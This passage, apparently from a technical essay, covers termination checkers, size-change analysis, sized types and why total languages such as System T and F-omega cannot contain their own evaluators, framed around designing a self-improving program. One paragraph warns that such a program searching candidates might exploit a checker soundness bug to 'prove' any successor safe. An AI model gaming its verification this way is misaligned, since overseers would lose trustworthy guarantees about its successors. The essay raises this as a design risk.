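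A measure is a quantity that falls at every call and cannot fall forever. Turner mentions a crude but general way to satisfy a structural checker by adding an argument that counts down, which works when one can compute a bound on the number of calls.

```
g 0     m n = 0
g (k+1) m n = m,             if n == 0 or m == n
            = n,             if m == 0
            = g k (m - n) n, if m > n
            = g k m (n - m), otherwise

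gcd m n = g (m + n) m n
```

Every call of `g` is on k, which is a part of k + 1, so the checker accepts it. The first equation is needed to complete the case analysis, although the program uses it only when both inputs are 0. With too small a bound, the program would still halt, but it would return the wrong answer 0 for some inputs. The programmer therefore still needs the argument about the sum, but now to show that the results are correct rather than that the program halts.

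### What the countdown costs

In a language with structural recursion, the countdown adds little more than one subtraction to each call. It adds more work in System T if the implementation evaluates arguments first, because the recursor then makes all m + n passes even when the answer is obvious. Finding that two inputs of one million each are equal takes two million passes. Harper calls the code "rather painful" and says that programs built on such encodings will be much slower than they should be.

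Some of the loss is unavoidable for primitive recursion on numbers. *On Primitive Recursive Algorithms and the Greatest Common Divisor Function* (Moschovakis, 2003) starts from a 1991 theorem by Loïc Colson about computing the smaller of two numbers. The natural program subtracts 1 from both numbers until either reaches 0, so it needs about one step for 1 and 1000. Colson's theorem implies that any primitive recursive program takes at least 1000 steps on either (1, 1000) or (1000, 1), because its loop must count down an argument fixed in advance.

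Moschovakis extends this to the greatest common divisor, even if addition, subtraction, halving, comparison and testing for even numbers each take a single step. Every primitive recursive program built from these operations takes at least a number of steps proportional to x + y on some arbitrarily large inputs x and y. Stein's algorithm, which halves even numbers and subtracts when both are odd, takes a number of steps proportional only to the number of digits.

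Harper's subtraction program is no better than this lower bound. On the inputs 1,000,000 and 1, it makes 999,999 calls. Moschovakis's result therefore shows only that primitive recursion cannot match a better algorithm, not that it makes Harper's program slower. The result also depends on which operations are built in. If the language supplies Turner's function for binary digits, a program can loop once for each digit of the two inputs and run one round of Stein's algorithm on each pass. A designer who chooses a language with bounded loops should therefore include many built-in operations, since each needs only one proof that it halts.

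### Checkers that keep track of sizes

Instead of asking programmers to rewrite gcd, one can teach the checker about subtraction. Walther recursion, named after Christoph Walther, does this by first analysing functions such as subtraction to find out whether their results can be larger than their arguments. Subtraction has the definition

```
0     - b     = 0
(a+1) - 0     = a + 1
(a+1) - (b+1) = a - b
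```

None of these equations gives a result larger than the first argument. If both arguments are positive, the third equation applies, and its result is at most a, which is smaller than a + 1. The checker can now accept a recursive call on m − n when it has established that m and n are both positive.

Telford and Turner built a similar analysis for a language in which functions can take other functions as arguments, which the existing test for Walther recursion did not handle. For each call, their checker estimates how much each argument changes in size, or marks the change as "unknown" if it cannot estimate it. It analyses zero and positive inputs separately. For a version of gcd that takes m and n and reports an error if both are zero, it finds that one call reduces m without changing n, and the other does the reverse, so it accepts the program for positive inputs. It also accepts quicksort.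 In 2000 it could not yet handle mergesort, which splits a list in half.

The checker must then combine such facts when several functions call each other or swap their arguments. *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination* (Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, 2001) gives a simple criterion. For each call in the program, the checker records which values definitely fall and which definitely do not rise. The program halts if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value fall infinitely often, because whole numbers and finite lists cannot keep shrinking forever.

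In gcd, an infinite run would have to use at least one of the two recursive calls infinitely often. If it is the call on m − n, then m falls infinitely often and never rises, which is impossible, and the same goes for n and the other call. A harder example from the paper is

```
p(m, n, r) = if r > 0 then p(m, r-1, n)
             else if n > 0 then p(r, n-1, m)
             else m
```

No single argument position decreases steadily, because the values keep changing places. But each call passes on all three values and subtracts 1 from one of them, so in an infinite run at least one value would have to decrease infinitely often. The checker detects this without hints from the programmer.

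To test any program, the checker represents each call as a graph, with an arrow from an old argument to a new one if the value falls or does not rise. It combines the graphs of calls that can follow one another until no new graphs appear. It then looks at the graphs that lead from a function back to itself and stay the same when combined with themselves. If each of these graphs has an argument that falls and ends up in its old position, the program halts.

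This process always ends, because each pair of arguments has only three possibilities: the value falls, it does not rise, or its change is unknown. That gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 graphs for a function with three arguments, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for one with six. Ordinary programs produce only a few of them. However, Lee and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. A self-improver could easily generate a strange program that would keep the checker running for years, so the designer should set a deadline and reject any program the checker has not finished by then. Idris 2, a language with dependent types, bases its termination checker on the size-change principle, as a comment in *Core.Termination.SizeChange* records.

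Sized types put the same information into the types. If Natⁱ is the type of numbers smaller than i, subtraction can have the type Natⁱ → Nat → Natⁱ, which means that any limit on the first argument also holds for the result. The type checker can use this fact wherever subtraction occurs, without examining its definition. Sized types help most with functions that take other functions as arguments. For example, the natural way to count the nodes of a tree in which each node has a list of subtrees is to apply the counting function to every subtree with the standard function `map`. The counting function is passed to `map` without an argument, so a structural checker cannot verify that the argument will be smaller. With sized types, the type of the subtrees records that they are smaller than the whole tree, so the checker accepts the program.

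Sized types have been hard to add to existing systems. In *Is Sized Typing for Coq Practical?*, Chan, Li and Bowman added them to the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) without requiring new annotations. Parts of the standard library then compiled so much more slowly that they judged the approach impractical as a replacement for the existing check.

### A measure with a proof

Suppose a function f(i, n) counts i upwards and stops when it reaches n. The size-change criterion detects no decrease, because i rises and n stays the same. The difference n − i does decrease, but the checker would have to construct that measure from the two arguments.

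A programmer can supply the measure instead. In Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, the programmer writes `decreases m + n` above the gcd program, and an automatic prover tries to show that each recursive call lowers the sum. Lean has a similar command, and its user can write the proof by hand if the automatic proof fails. This method covers far more programs, because the measure can use any mathematics that the proof system can express. Membership is still decidable if the proof comes with the program, since the checker only has to check the proof, not find it.

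Altenkirch shows how a type theory can treat such a definition as structural recursion. A value is accessible if every smaller value is accessible. The function takes an extra argument, a proof that its original argument is accessible. From this proof it can extract a proof for any smaller value, and it must do so before calling itself on that value. The recursive calls are then on parts of the proof, which takes the place of the number k in Turner's countdown.

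Turner did not require proofs because he wanted to keep programs and proofs separate for beginners. That reason does not apply to a self-improving program, particularly if it already has to prove things about its successors. The proof need not slow the program down either. Harper describes how the NuPRL system keeps the termination proof separate from the code, so the machine never executes the proof.

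### The Collatz program

No one has found a measure for the Collatz program, which halves even numbers, turns an odd n into 3n + 1 and stops at 1. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program reaches 1 from every positive starting number. By 2020 David Barina had confirmed this by computer for all starting numbers below 2^68, but that doesn't prove it for larger ones.

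Each of the checkers above rejects the program, because 3n + 1 is neither a part of n nor smaller than n, and nobody can supply a measure with a proof that it decreases. Harper expects that any eventual proof of termination will be "quite nasty", and in a language like System T the program itself would have to reflect that proof.

The rejection applies to the program, not to the function it computes. If the conjecture is true, a Collatz program that returns its final number always returns 1, so it computes the same function as a program that returns 1 immediately. If a successor needs the number of steps, it can run the procedure with a fixed limit and report failure if it reaches that limit. Every checker described here can accept that version.

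### Why every sound checker rejects some halting programs

A checker is sound if it accepts only programs that always halt. No sound checker can accept all such programs. Turner (2006) gives a short argument for this in a footnote to *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*.

Take any sound checker for programs that turn a whole number into a whole number. Go through all possible texts in order, run the checker on each, and number the ones it accepts p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Now define

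D(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

A program can compute D(n) by finding pₙ, the nth program the checker accepts, running it on n, and adding one. This program always halts, because the checker accepts only programs that halt. But D differs from each pₙ on input n, so the checker rejects every program that computes D.

If a checker accepted a program for the D built from its own list of accepted programs, say as number 50, then D(50) would have to equal D(50) + 1. When run on 50, the program would call itself forever, so the checker would not be sound. We could extend the original checker to accept one program for D as a special case, but the same construction would then give a new function that the extended checker misses.

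No program in the language can compute functions like D. Most rejections in practice are instead like that of gcd, where the programmer can find an acceptable program for the same function.

### Errors in real termination checkers

Checkers that accept more programs need more complicated rules, and some published checkers have accepted definitions they should have rejected. Such an error is serious in a proof assistant, because a proof by induction is a recursive function, and a recursive function that never halts can "prove" a false statement.

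In late 2013, Maxime Dénès reported such a problem on Coq's mailing list. It involved an axiom called propositional extensionality, which says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. Many users considered the axiom harmless. The example uses a recursively defined proposition T. Each proof of T wraps up a function from False to T, where False is a proposition with no proofs. Both T and "False implies T" are easy to prove, so the axiom makes them equal. One can then define a function that

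1. takes a proof of T and unwraps the function inside it;
2. uses the equality to treat that function as a proof of T;
3. calls itself on the result, and claims to return a proof of False.

Coq's checker accepted the call because the unwrapped function was part of the original proof. But after the change of type, that part need not be smaller in any useful sense. T has a proof, so applying the function to that proof gives a proof of False. Coq's developers made the rule stricter in version 8.5 and warned that some existing programs with complicated dependent types might stop working. Agda, another proof assistant with dependent types, had a similar problem when combined with a different axiom. Its manual now includes an example that its stricter check rejects.

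Agda's sized types caused a contradiction without any axioms. Agda has a largest size, ∞, for data with no stated limit, and for convenience it treats ∞ as smaller than itself. A function that may call itself on any smaller size can therefore keep calling itself at size ∞ forever. Users proved False this way and posted the proofs to Agda's issue tracker, and Agda's developers have since excluded sized types from its safe mode.

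In these cases, people found the error by deliberately constructing a proof of False, not by seeing an ordinary program hang. A self-improving program that tries millions of candidates against a checker may well find such an error too, especially if it is searching partly for candidates the checker will accept. With a proof of False, it could prove that any successor halts and behaves well, whether or not it does.

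Lean's design reduces this risk. Its core checker, the kernel, has no rules for recursive function definitions, only recursors like the one in System T, generalised to all user-defined data types. A separate program translates each recursive definition into recursors, using accessibility proofs where necessary, and the kernel checks the translation. If the translator makes a mistake about termination, the kernel should reject the result. A designer can use the same arrangement to put the termination analysis in a program that nobody has to trust. However, Lean compiles the original definition instead of running the translated one. This avoids the slow countdowns, but users also have to trust the compiler.

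### How much work the annotations take

The best early figures come from Liquid Haskell, a tool that adds automatically checked conditions to the types of Haskell programs. Vazou, Seidel and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 lines of widely used libraries in *Refinement Types for Haskell* (2014). It proved that 96% of the recursive functions terminate, and needed 1.7 lines of termination annotations per 100 lines of code. These were mature libraries by skilled programmers, who tend to write recursion in familiar patterns. Programs generated by a search might need more annotations.

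Language models can now write many of the annotations. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a verifier would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Each language had different tasks, so the gaps do not measure the languages alone. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

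These rates cover entire tasks, so they do not separate failures to prove that a loop ends from failures to write the right program or prove it correct. The Dafny figure gives some indication of how often models can prove termination, since Dafny by default requires a termination proof for every loop and recursive function. A model that succeeded under that default also passed the termination check, often without an annotation because Dafny infers simple termination measures itself.

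## Why a total language cannot contain its own evaluator

After a checker accepts a successor, the self-improver would naturally test it on some inputs before handing over control. The self-improver holds the successor as text, so it needs an evaluator to run it. But if the self-improver is written in the same total language as its successors, it cannot contain an evaluator for all of them. The proof is about as short as Strachey's proof for the halting problem, and almost every practical language meets its assumptions.

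### The diagonal argument

Consider the programs of a total language that take a whole number and return a whole number. Each of them has a code, which is also a whole number. (A program's text becomes a number if we read its characters as digits.) Suppose the language contains an evaluator u, so that

u(c, x) = f(x)

whenever c is the code of a program f. The construction of Turner's function D, with u running the programs, then leads to a contradiction:

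1. Define p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This program belongs to the language, because it only calls u and adds one.
2. p therefore has a code, say 666, and since it always halts, it returns some number n on input 666.
3. By the definition of p, n = u(666, 666) + 1. But u(666, 666) is the number that p returns on 666, which is n. So n = n + 1, which no number satisfies.

The language therefore contains no such u. The code 666 comes from a version by the programming-language researcher Conor McBride, who named the program `evil`, according to a reader's comment on Andrej Bauer's blog post *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016).

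The proof also works for programs that return only yes or no. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* gives it for the FOR language, which stores both data and coded programs as lists. A program called `inverse` runs a coded program on that program's own code, then returns TRUE if the result is FALSE and FALSE otherwise. If `inverse` ran on its own code, it would have to return TRUE exactly when it returned FALSE. So FOR cannot contain even a program that only reports whether any given FOR program passes a given test.

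### The same program in a universal language

A universal language does contain its own evaluator. *Efficient self-interpretation in lambda calculus* describes one for the untyped λ-calculus that runs about 35 times slower than direct execution. A programmer can use such an evaluator to write p, and p again has a code, say 666.

When p runs on 666, it calls the evaluator u(666, 666), which simulates p on 666. The simulated p also calls u(666, 666), which starts another simulation inside the first, and so on without end. No simulation ever returns a result, so p never adds one. The equation p(666) = p(666) + 1 causes no contradiction, because neither side has a value.

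In a thesis on self-interpreters, Verkleij proves that an evaluator must run forever on some inputs even if it has to be correct only for programs that halt on every input and may return anything for the others. If it always halted, p would always halt too, and the evaluator would then have to be correct about p.

### What the argument assumes

The program p uses x twice, once as a code and once as ordinary data, so all codes must have a single type that programs can take as input. The language must also let p pass the same value to both inputs of u and add one to the result. LOOP, System T, System F and F-omega all meet these conditions. Ding and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that the proof covers any class of total functions that can express something like "add one".

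A very weak total language can contain an evaluator for its own one-input programs. In one such language, each one-input program ignores its input and returns a fixed number, which is also the program's code. The language also has a two-input program that returns its first input, and this program is the evaluator. The diagonal argument fails because p(x) would be x + 1, which is not constant and so is not in the language. But nobody could write a useful successor in such a language.

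The argument does not depend on how the language assigns codes to programs. Ding and Zhang note that the assignment need not even be computable, so a cleverer encoding does not help. The evaluator may also behave in any way on numbers that are not codes. In practice, an interpreter receives text, checks its types, and reports an error if the check fails. Ding and Zhang argue that F-omega cannot contain such an interpreter for itself, assuming that it also has a function that joins two codes into the code of an application.

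The assumption that all codes have one type is easier to give up. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, wrote a typed self-interpreter for F-omega in which each code's type depends on the type of the program it represents, so the type checker rejects the diagonal program.

### Bauer's fixed-point form

Bauer proved a more general version for System T, and Verkleij sets it out in full. Bauer's theorem is that if a language has an evaluator for every type, and all codes have the same type C, then every function f from a type to itself has a fixed point, which is a value a with f(a) = a.

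To see why, take any function f from A to A. Let u be the evaluator for programs of type C → A, which take a code and return a value of type A. Define

N = λx. f(u x x)

The variable x has type C, so N has type C → A and u can run it. Let c be the code of N, and let a = u c c. Then

a = u c c = N c = f(u c c) = f(a).

The second equality holds because u turns the code c back into N, and the third follows from the definition of N. So a is a fixed point of f. But the function that adds one to a number has no fixed point, so System T has no such evaluator. N is the program p from the diagonal argument when f adds one, and is essentially `inverse` when f swaps TRUE and FALSE.

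The construction also shows how an evaluator would restore the self-application that the type system excludes. In the untyped λ-calculus, the term (λx. f(xx))(λx. f(xx)) is a fixed point of f, for any f. Simple types exclude this term because xx has no type. But with an evaluator u, the term u x x does have a type, and it applies the program coded by x to its own code.

Verkleij extends the theorem from System T to every strongly normalizing calculus that includes the simply typed λ-calculus. The calculus does not need built-in numbers, because the number n can be a term that applies a given function n times, as in System F. Adding one then means applying the function once more. A fixed point of adding one would have a normal form containing one more application than itself.

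Perhaps the evaluator could return the code of the result instead of the result itself. Such a program is a normalizer: it takes the code of any term and returns the code of that term's normal form. Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, lists three simple programs that are enough to extend Bauer's proof to normalizers:

- `quote` takes a number and returns the code of the term for that number;
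- `decode` takes the code of a number's term and returns the number;
- `app` takes the codes of two terms and returns the code of the first applied to the second.

Suppose System T also had a normalizer r. For any function f from numbers to numbers, define

N = λx. f(decode(r(app x (quote x))))

and let c be the code of N. When N runs on c, `app` builds the code of the term "N applied to c", r finds the code of its result, and `decode` turns that code into a number. So N c = f(N c), and f has a fixed point. System T can express all three helper programs, so it cannot contain a normalizer for itself.

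### What a total language can do with its own programs

Most work on programs does not involve running them. A System T program can read the text of another, print it, replace one part with another, and check its types if the text gives the types of the variables. It can also combine programs. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* mentions a FOR program that takes the codes of two programs and returns the code of a program that runs one on the result of the other.

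A program in a total language can even obtain its own text. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, presents the construction for universal languages, where Stephen Kleene proved it in 1938, but it also works in LOOP. Let S(q, x) take the code q of a two-input program and return the code of the one-input program that we get by fixing the first input at x. S only edits text. Now take any program f(e, y), and define

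d(q, y) = f(S(q, q), y).

Let c be the code of d, and let e = S(c, c). On input y, the program with code e runs d on c and y, which gives f(S(c, c), y) = f(e, y). The program with code e therefore behaves like f with its own code as the first input.

A self-improver in a total language can use this to read its own code, change part of it and output the changed version as a successor. If the language also contained its own evaluator u, the same construction with f(e, y) = u(e, y) + 1 would produce a program whose result on every input is one more than that same result, which is a contradiction.

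A total language can also carry out a single reduction step on any coded program. Greg Brown built a System T term that repeats such steps on coded System T terms up to a given limit. The term takes up 336 kibibytes even in condensed form, so he generated it with a program in Idris 2. He reasons that no System T program can compute, from any term's code, a limit high enough to finish reducing that term, because such a program combined with his term would give a normalizer for System T written in System T itself.

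Type checking is harder in a language with dependent types. Rocq accepts a trivial proof of the equation p(5) = 0 if running p on 5 gives 0, so its type checker must run programs. A total language of this kind cannot contain its own type checker. Otherwise one could write a program that takes a code x, uses the checker to test whether the trivial proof works for "program x returns 0 on input x", and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Given its own code, this program would return 1 exactly when it returned 0. A designer can avoid this by requiring proofs that list each step of a computation, because a simpler checker can then check the steps one by one.

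Each successor can still run in the language because it is a program in that language. A programmer can include its text in a larger program and call it as a function. The larger program can also contain a finite list of successors and choose between them by number.

A single LOOP program can even run any program from an infinite but restricted class, such as the LOOP programs with loops nested at most two deep. The Bounding Theorem gives a number of steps that, with a small allowance for the uncounted LOOP and END markers, is always enough for such a program to finish. The evaluator can compute this number and simulate that many steps, but its own loops must be nested more than two deep. Otherwise p would also belong to the class, because adding one to the evaluator's result needs no extra loop, and the contradiction would return.

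### The link with consistency

In Rocq and Lean, a type can serve as a statement, and a term of that type is a proof of it. Such a language is consistent as a logic if False has no proof. In a comment on Bauer's post, Dan Doel connects normalizers with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose such a language contained a normalizer for all its own terms, together with a proof that the normalizer always returns a normal form of the same type. One could then argue inside the language as follows:

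1. Suppose there is a code for a proof of False.
2. The normalizer turns it into the code of a proof of False in normal form.
3. No term in normal form has type False, as one can show by going through the possible forms.
4. So there is no code for a proof of False.

If a total language contained its own evaluator, it would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Doel at first doubted that typed representations could avoid this problem, but in a second comment he said this intuition might be wrong, since Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter exists in a consistent language.

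Gödel's theorem rules out having both the normalizer and a proof that it is correct. When all codes have one type, the diagonal argument rules out the normalizer even without such a proof.

The diagonal argument gives a reason, besides Gödel's theorem, why Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every System T program halts. If it could, it could also prove that an evaluator for System T always halts. System T can compute every function that Peano arithmetic proves total, so it would contain its own evaluator, which the diagonal argument rules out.

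### Testing successors from inside the language

Suppose a designer writes a self-improver in System F and, so that it can test System F candidates, writes a program v(candidate, input) that is meant to return the candidate's result. If v passes the type checker, it always halts, so it must give a wrong answer for some candidate. One such candidate is p(x) = v(x, x) + 1, which v gets wrong when the input is p's own code. Ordinary tests might never reveal the error, because v could be right about every candidate the designer tried.

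This candidate contains a copy of v, and a successor that is supposed to test its own successors may well contain one too. The designer therefore cannot exclude every program containing v without also excluding successors that inherit the test routine, even though containing v does not by itself make v wrong about them.

The designer could instead compile each candidate into a test program. The combined program belongs to System F, so it halts, and it gives the right results. But the self-improver receives the candidate as data, so it cannot run the combined program from inside System F. It can write the program's text, but something outside the language has to run that text and return the results.

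If the self-improver has to do the testing itself, the designer can limit candidate successors to a weaker language than the self-improver's own. For example, a program in System F can evaluate every System T program, because second-order arithmetic can prove that they all halt. The self-improver could then run every candidate to completion, but no candidate could contain the evaluator that tested it.

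## Typed self-interpreters and what they leave out

Brown and Palsberg wrote a typed self-interpreter for F-omega, which many people had thought impossible. In *A Study In Meta*, Verkleij (2021) quotes Turner's statement that a language in which all programs terminate can never express its own interpreter.

The result does not contradict the diagonal argument, because Brown and Palsberg's interpreter does a different job from an evaluator. It also needs its input in a special form, which a self-improver cannot produce from the text of an arbitrary successor.

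### Recovering a program and computing its result

Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, distinguish a self-recognizer, which only recovers a program from its code, from a self-evaluator, which returns the code of the program's result. Érdi (2017), in slides of the same title, illustrates the difference with a small language that has numbers, addition and strings, and represents programs as strings. A program called unquote turns the string "3 + 5" into the term 3 + 5, which the language then reduces to 8 as usual. A normalizer turns the string "3 + 5" into the string "8". Brown and Palsberg's 2016 interpreter for F-omega, like unquote, only recovers the program.

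If a language also had a program that turned any term into its code, one could build a normalizer by unquoting a code and quoting the result. No such program exists, even in the untyped λ-calculus. The terms (λx.x)M and M reduce to the same result, so the program would have to give the same answer for both, but different terms need different codes. *From Self-Interpreters to Normalization by Evaluation* (Boespflug, 2009) therefore adds quotation to the calculus as a primitive operation. In practice, a compiler or some other tool that reads the program's text has to do the quoting.

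A program that returned the code of a term's normal form would be enough to build a normalizer. Such a program is easy to write for numbers, but Verkleij conjectures that the untyped calculus has none that works for terms in general.

### From System F to System U

Brown and Palsberg's *Self-Representation in Girard's System U* traces the question to a 1991 paper by Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee, who asked whether System F could represent its own programs with typed codes. Pfenning and Lee concluded that this "seems to be impossible", but they did represent System F in F-omega. Both calculi are strongly normalizing.

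The difficulty came from programs that take types as arguments. Such a program has a type ΠX. B, where B can mention X. To treat all these programs alike, Pfenning and Lee's representation needed a variable that could stand for any B. Because B can mention X, that variable had to range over functions from types to types. F-omega has such variables and System F does not. But F-omega programs can also take functions on types as arguments, and functions on those, and so on. F-omega classifies all these by kind, just as it classifies terms by type. Representing F-omega in the same way requires a variable that ranges over kinds, which F-omega lacks.

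Every language seemed to need a stronger one to represent it. In 2009 Tillmann Rendel, Klaus Ostermann and Christian Hofer conjectured that variables over kinds would require a still higher form of polymorphism. They built a typed self-interpreter for an extension of F-omega with a type of all types, as in Martin-Löf's first theory, but that calculus is not strongly normalizing.

Brown and Palsberg showed in 2015 that the sequence can stop at System U, which adds variables over kinds to F-omega. System U can represent itself, and its type checker always finishes. But Girard had already shown that System U is inconsistent as a logic, and some of its well-typed terms reduce forever. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) calls the self-interpreter "acceptable" for this reason. The System U self-interpreter was compatible with the belief that total languages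 cannot interpret themselves, but the 2016 self-interpreter for F-omega challenged that belief because F-omega is strongly normalizing.

### How F-omega represents its own programs

Brown and Palsberg require every code to be in normal form and different programs to have different codes. Ding and Zhang explain that each condition rules out a trivial solution. If codes did not have to be in normal form, every program could serve as its own code, and unquote could be the identity function. If different programs could share a code, each program's code could be its normal form, and unquote could again be the identity function.

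The paper starts with a simple representation that meets both conditions. Take the System F type of truth values and one of its members:

Bool = ΠX. X → X → X
true = ΛX.λx:X.λy:X. x

The program (λb:Bool. b) true applies the identity function to true. It is not in normal form, because it applies a λ-term to an argument. To get its code, put a variable m in front of the function, and then bind m on the outside:

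λm:(ΠX. X → X). m (Bool → Bool) (λb:Bool. b) true

The variable m takes two arguments, the type of a function and then the function itself. Nothing in the code can reduce, because m is only a variable. In a larger program, the quoting tool puts m in front of every term that the program applies to a type or to another term.

To recover the program, unquote replaces m with the identity function:

unquote = ΛX.λq:((ΠY. Y → Y) → X). q (ΛY.λy:Y. y)

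For the example, this gives

(ΛY.λy:Y. y) (Bool → Bool) (λb:Bool. b) true

which reduces to (λb:Bool. b) true, the original program. Ordinary reduction then continues to true. The code of true itself is λm.true, because true contains no applications. The two programs therefore have different codes, even though they have the same normal form.

The code of a program of type A has type (ΠX. X → X) → A, abbreviated Exp A. A code of type Exp Bool stands for a program of type Bool, and unquote has type ΠX. Exp X → X. It can return a truth value for one code and a function for another because the type checker can determine the result's type from the code's type.

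All of this also works in System F, so System F has a typed self-interpreter, despite Pfenning and Lee's conclusion. But a program that receives such a code can do little except recover the original program. It cannot find out how long the original program is or whether it starts with a λ, because the only function of type ΠX. X → X is the identity.

### A representation that programs can inspect

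Brown and Palsberg solve this with a second representation, which uses separate variables to mark functions, applications, functions on types and applications to types. A program that processes a code supplies its own function for each of these variables and chooses a function F on types, which determines the type of the result.

For unquote, F returns each type unchanged, and the function for application applies one term to another. For measuring a program's size, F returns the type of whole numbers for every type, and the function for application adds the sizes of the two parts, plus one. If each variable, λ, Λ and application counts as one, the example program has size 7, with 2 from the identity function, 4 from true and 1 from the application.

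The paper also gives programs that test whether a code stands for a function and whether it stands for a term in normal form. Another program translates programs into continuation-passing style, in which a function passes its result to another function instead of returning it. Since F is a function from types to types, this representation needs F-omega and does not readily work in System F.

The second representation also avoids the variables over kinds that Pfenning and Lee needed. Suppose the quoted program applies f to C, where C is a type or a function on types. The code includes a small function that takes f and returns f C. The type of the variable that marks this application only has to mention the types of f and f C, which are ordinary types whatever the kind of C.

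### Why the type checker rejects the diagonal program

For F-omega, the diagonal argument would use the term

p = λx.λy.((unquote x) x)

Here λy does the work of adding one, because putting λy in front of a term always gives a different term. Write ⌜p⌝ for the code of p. If p could run on its own code, the result would be

p ⌜p⌝ = λy.((unquote ⌜p⌝) ⌜p⌝) = λy.(p ⌜p⌝).

In a strongly normalizing calculus, p ⌜p⌝ would have a normal form v, and v would have to equal λy.v, which is impossible because no finite term equals a longer term that contains it. So if p ⌜p⌝ had a type, unquote could not exist.

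In (unquote x) x, the first x is the code of a function, so it needs the type Exp (S → T) for some S and T. The second x is that function's argument, so it needs the type S. If x has only one type, then S must equal Exp (S → T), which contains S. No finite type satisfies this, for the same reason that λx.xx has no simple type.

System F and F-omega can type λx.xx by making x polymorphic, and the same method works for p. If x has the type V = ΠX. Exp X, which means "a code for a program of any type you like", we can set X to V → Bool, unquote x to get a function from V to Bool, and apply that function to x. This gives p a type, but p then accepts only arguments of type V. It can't be applied to its own code, which has type Exp (V → B) for some type B. It can't be applied to any other closed term either, because no closed term has type V. Unquoting such a term would produce a member of every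 type, including types that have no members.

This obstacle disappears if all codes have a single type, as in Bauer's version of the argument, because p can then always take its own code as input.

### Bauer's interpreter for System T

Soon after the F-omega paper, Andrej Bauer noticed that its conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He gave one for System T. The code of a program is a pair that contains

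- the program's Gödel number, which is its text written as a number;
- a value of the program's own type, namely its normal form.

The code for 3 + 5 is the number for the text "3 + 5" paired with 8. Both parts of a code are in normal form, and different programs have different codes because their numbers differ. The interpreter returns the second part of the code. System T has no polymorphism, so it needs a separate interpreter for each type, but each is this same one-step program.

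The interpreter returns an already reduced program that is equal to the original under the reduction rules. Verkleij calls a self-recognizer weak if it recovers programs only up to this equality.

Bauer wrote that he had "abused" the definition and that the field needed a better one. Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has structural properties that his lacks. Pfenning and Lee had called these properties reflexivity, without formally defining the term. One commenter replied that the definition of an interpreter in Bauer's note was too narrow because it would exclude interpreters in the "finally tagless" style, where a program consists of calls to functions such as "apply" and "add", and each interpreter supplies its own versions of them. The commenter argued that these programs behave exactly as interpreters do. Brown and Palsberg's second representation works in much the same way, so a definition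 that excluded this style would also exclude their result.

But Bauer's pairs also behave correctly on properly quoted programs, so that cannot be the whole test. Another commenter, András Kovács, pointed out that nothing inside the language shows that the number and the value in a pair belong together. For example, a pair of the number for "3 + 5" and the value 9 has the right type, and the interpreter returns 9. If a self-improver edited the number to improve a program, the interpreter would still run the old version.

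Verkleij proposes a stricter requirement, that one should be able to define a function on codes by cases, with a case each for variables, applications and functions. Each case should receive the codes of the program's parts. Bauer's pairs fail this requirement. The program (λf.0) M, where M is any function on numbers, always has the value 0, so its code contains nothing about M except M's text. Recovering the code of M would require computing M from that text, which would take the evaluator that System T cannot contain.

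Bauer also showed that in System T, typed codes for programs of type A must have a type whose level is at least that of A. The type of numbers, Int, has level 0, and the level of A → B is the larger of the level of B and one more than the level of A. Int → Int therefore has level 1 and (Int → Int) → Int has level 2, so numbers cannot serve as codes for functions on numbers, and functions on numbers cannot serve as codes for programs of type (Int → Int) → Int.

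The proof shows that if the codes had a lower level, one could store any function from codes to A inside a value of type A. The fixed-point construction would then work again. Bauer's pairs meet the requirement because each one contains a value of type A.

### Interpreters that do their own type checking

The interpreter that Ding and Zhang consider for F-omega does its own type checking, like GHCi, the interactive interpreter for Haskell. Numbers serve as codes for all terms, including badly typed ones. Their function interp takes a code. If the term is well typed, interp returns the code of its normal form, and otherwise it returns a special error value. They also assume a function apply that takes the code of a term e and a number n, and returns the code of the term e n. They then define

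p = λx.λy. interp(apply x x)

Since x is now always a number, p and p ⌜p⌝ both have types. Let N be the normal form of p ⌜p⌝. Then apply returns the code of p ⌜p⌝, interp returns the code of N, and so

N = λy.⌜N⌝.

Ding and Zhang treat this as a contradiction, but their assumption that different terms have different codes does not make it one. In Brown and Palsberg's version, v would have to contain itself, whereas here N only has to contain its own code, which is a number. A coding could assign 5 to the term λy.5 and other numbers to all other terms, and then N = λy.5 would satisfy the equation.

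With a standard Gödel numbering, the contradiction does follow, because the code of a term is larger than any number that occurs in it. The term for the number 5 contains five applications, and a term's code grows with its length. The code of N would therefore have to be larger than itself.

A small change to p removes the need for this extra assumption:

p′ = λx. if interp(apply x x) = ⌜0⌝ then 1 else 0

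F-omega can compare numbers, so it can express p′ if it can express interp and apply. If p′ returns 0 when run on its own code, then interp returned ⌜0⌝, so p′ should have returned 1. If it returns 1, then interp returned ⌜1⌝, which differs from ⌜0⌝, so p′ should have returned 0. Therefore, F-omega cannot contain both interp and apply for any coding that gives different terms different codes.

With a standard coding, apply only has to join two pieces of text, which F-omega can easily do, so interp must be the function that F-omega cannot define. Other codings make interp easy to define and apply impossible, as Verkleij's normalizer shows.

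### A normalizer that looks up the answer

Brown and Palsberg left open whether a strongly normalizing calculus can contain its own normalizer. Verkleij answers that it can, provided it has pairs. Start with any suitable coding and define a new one, in which the code of a program M is the pair

(old code of M, old code of the normal form of M).

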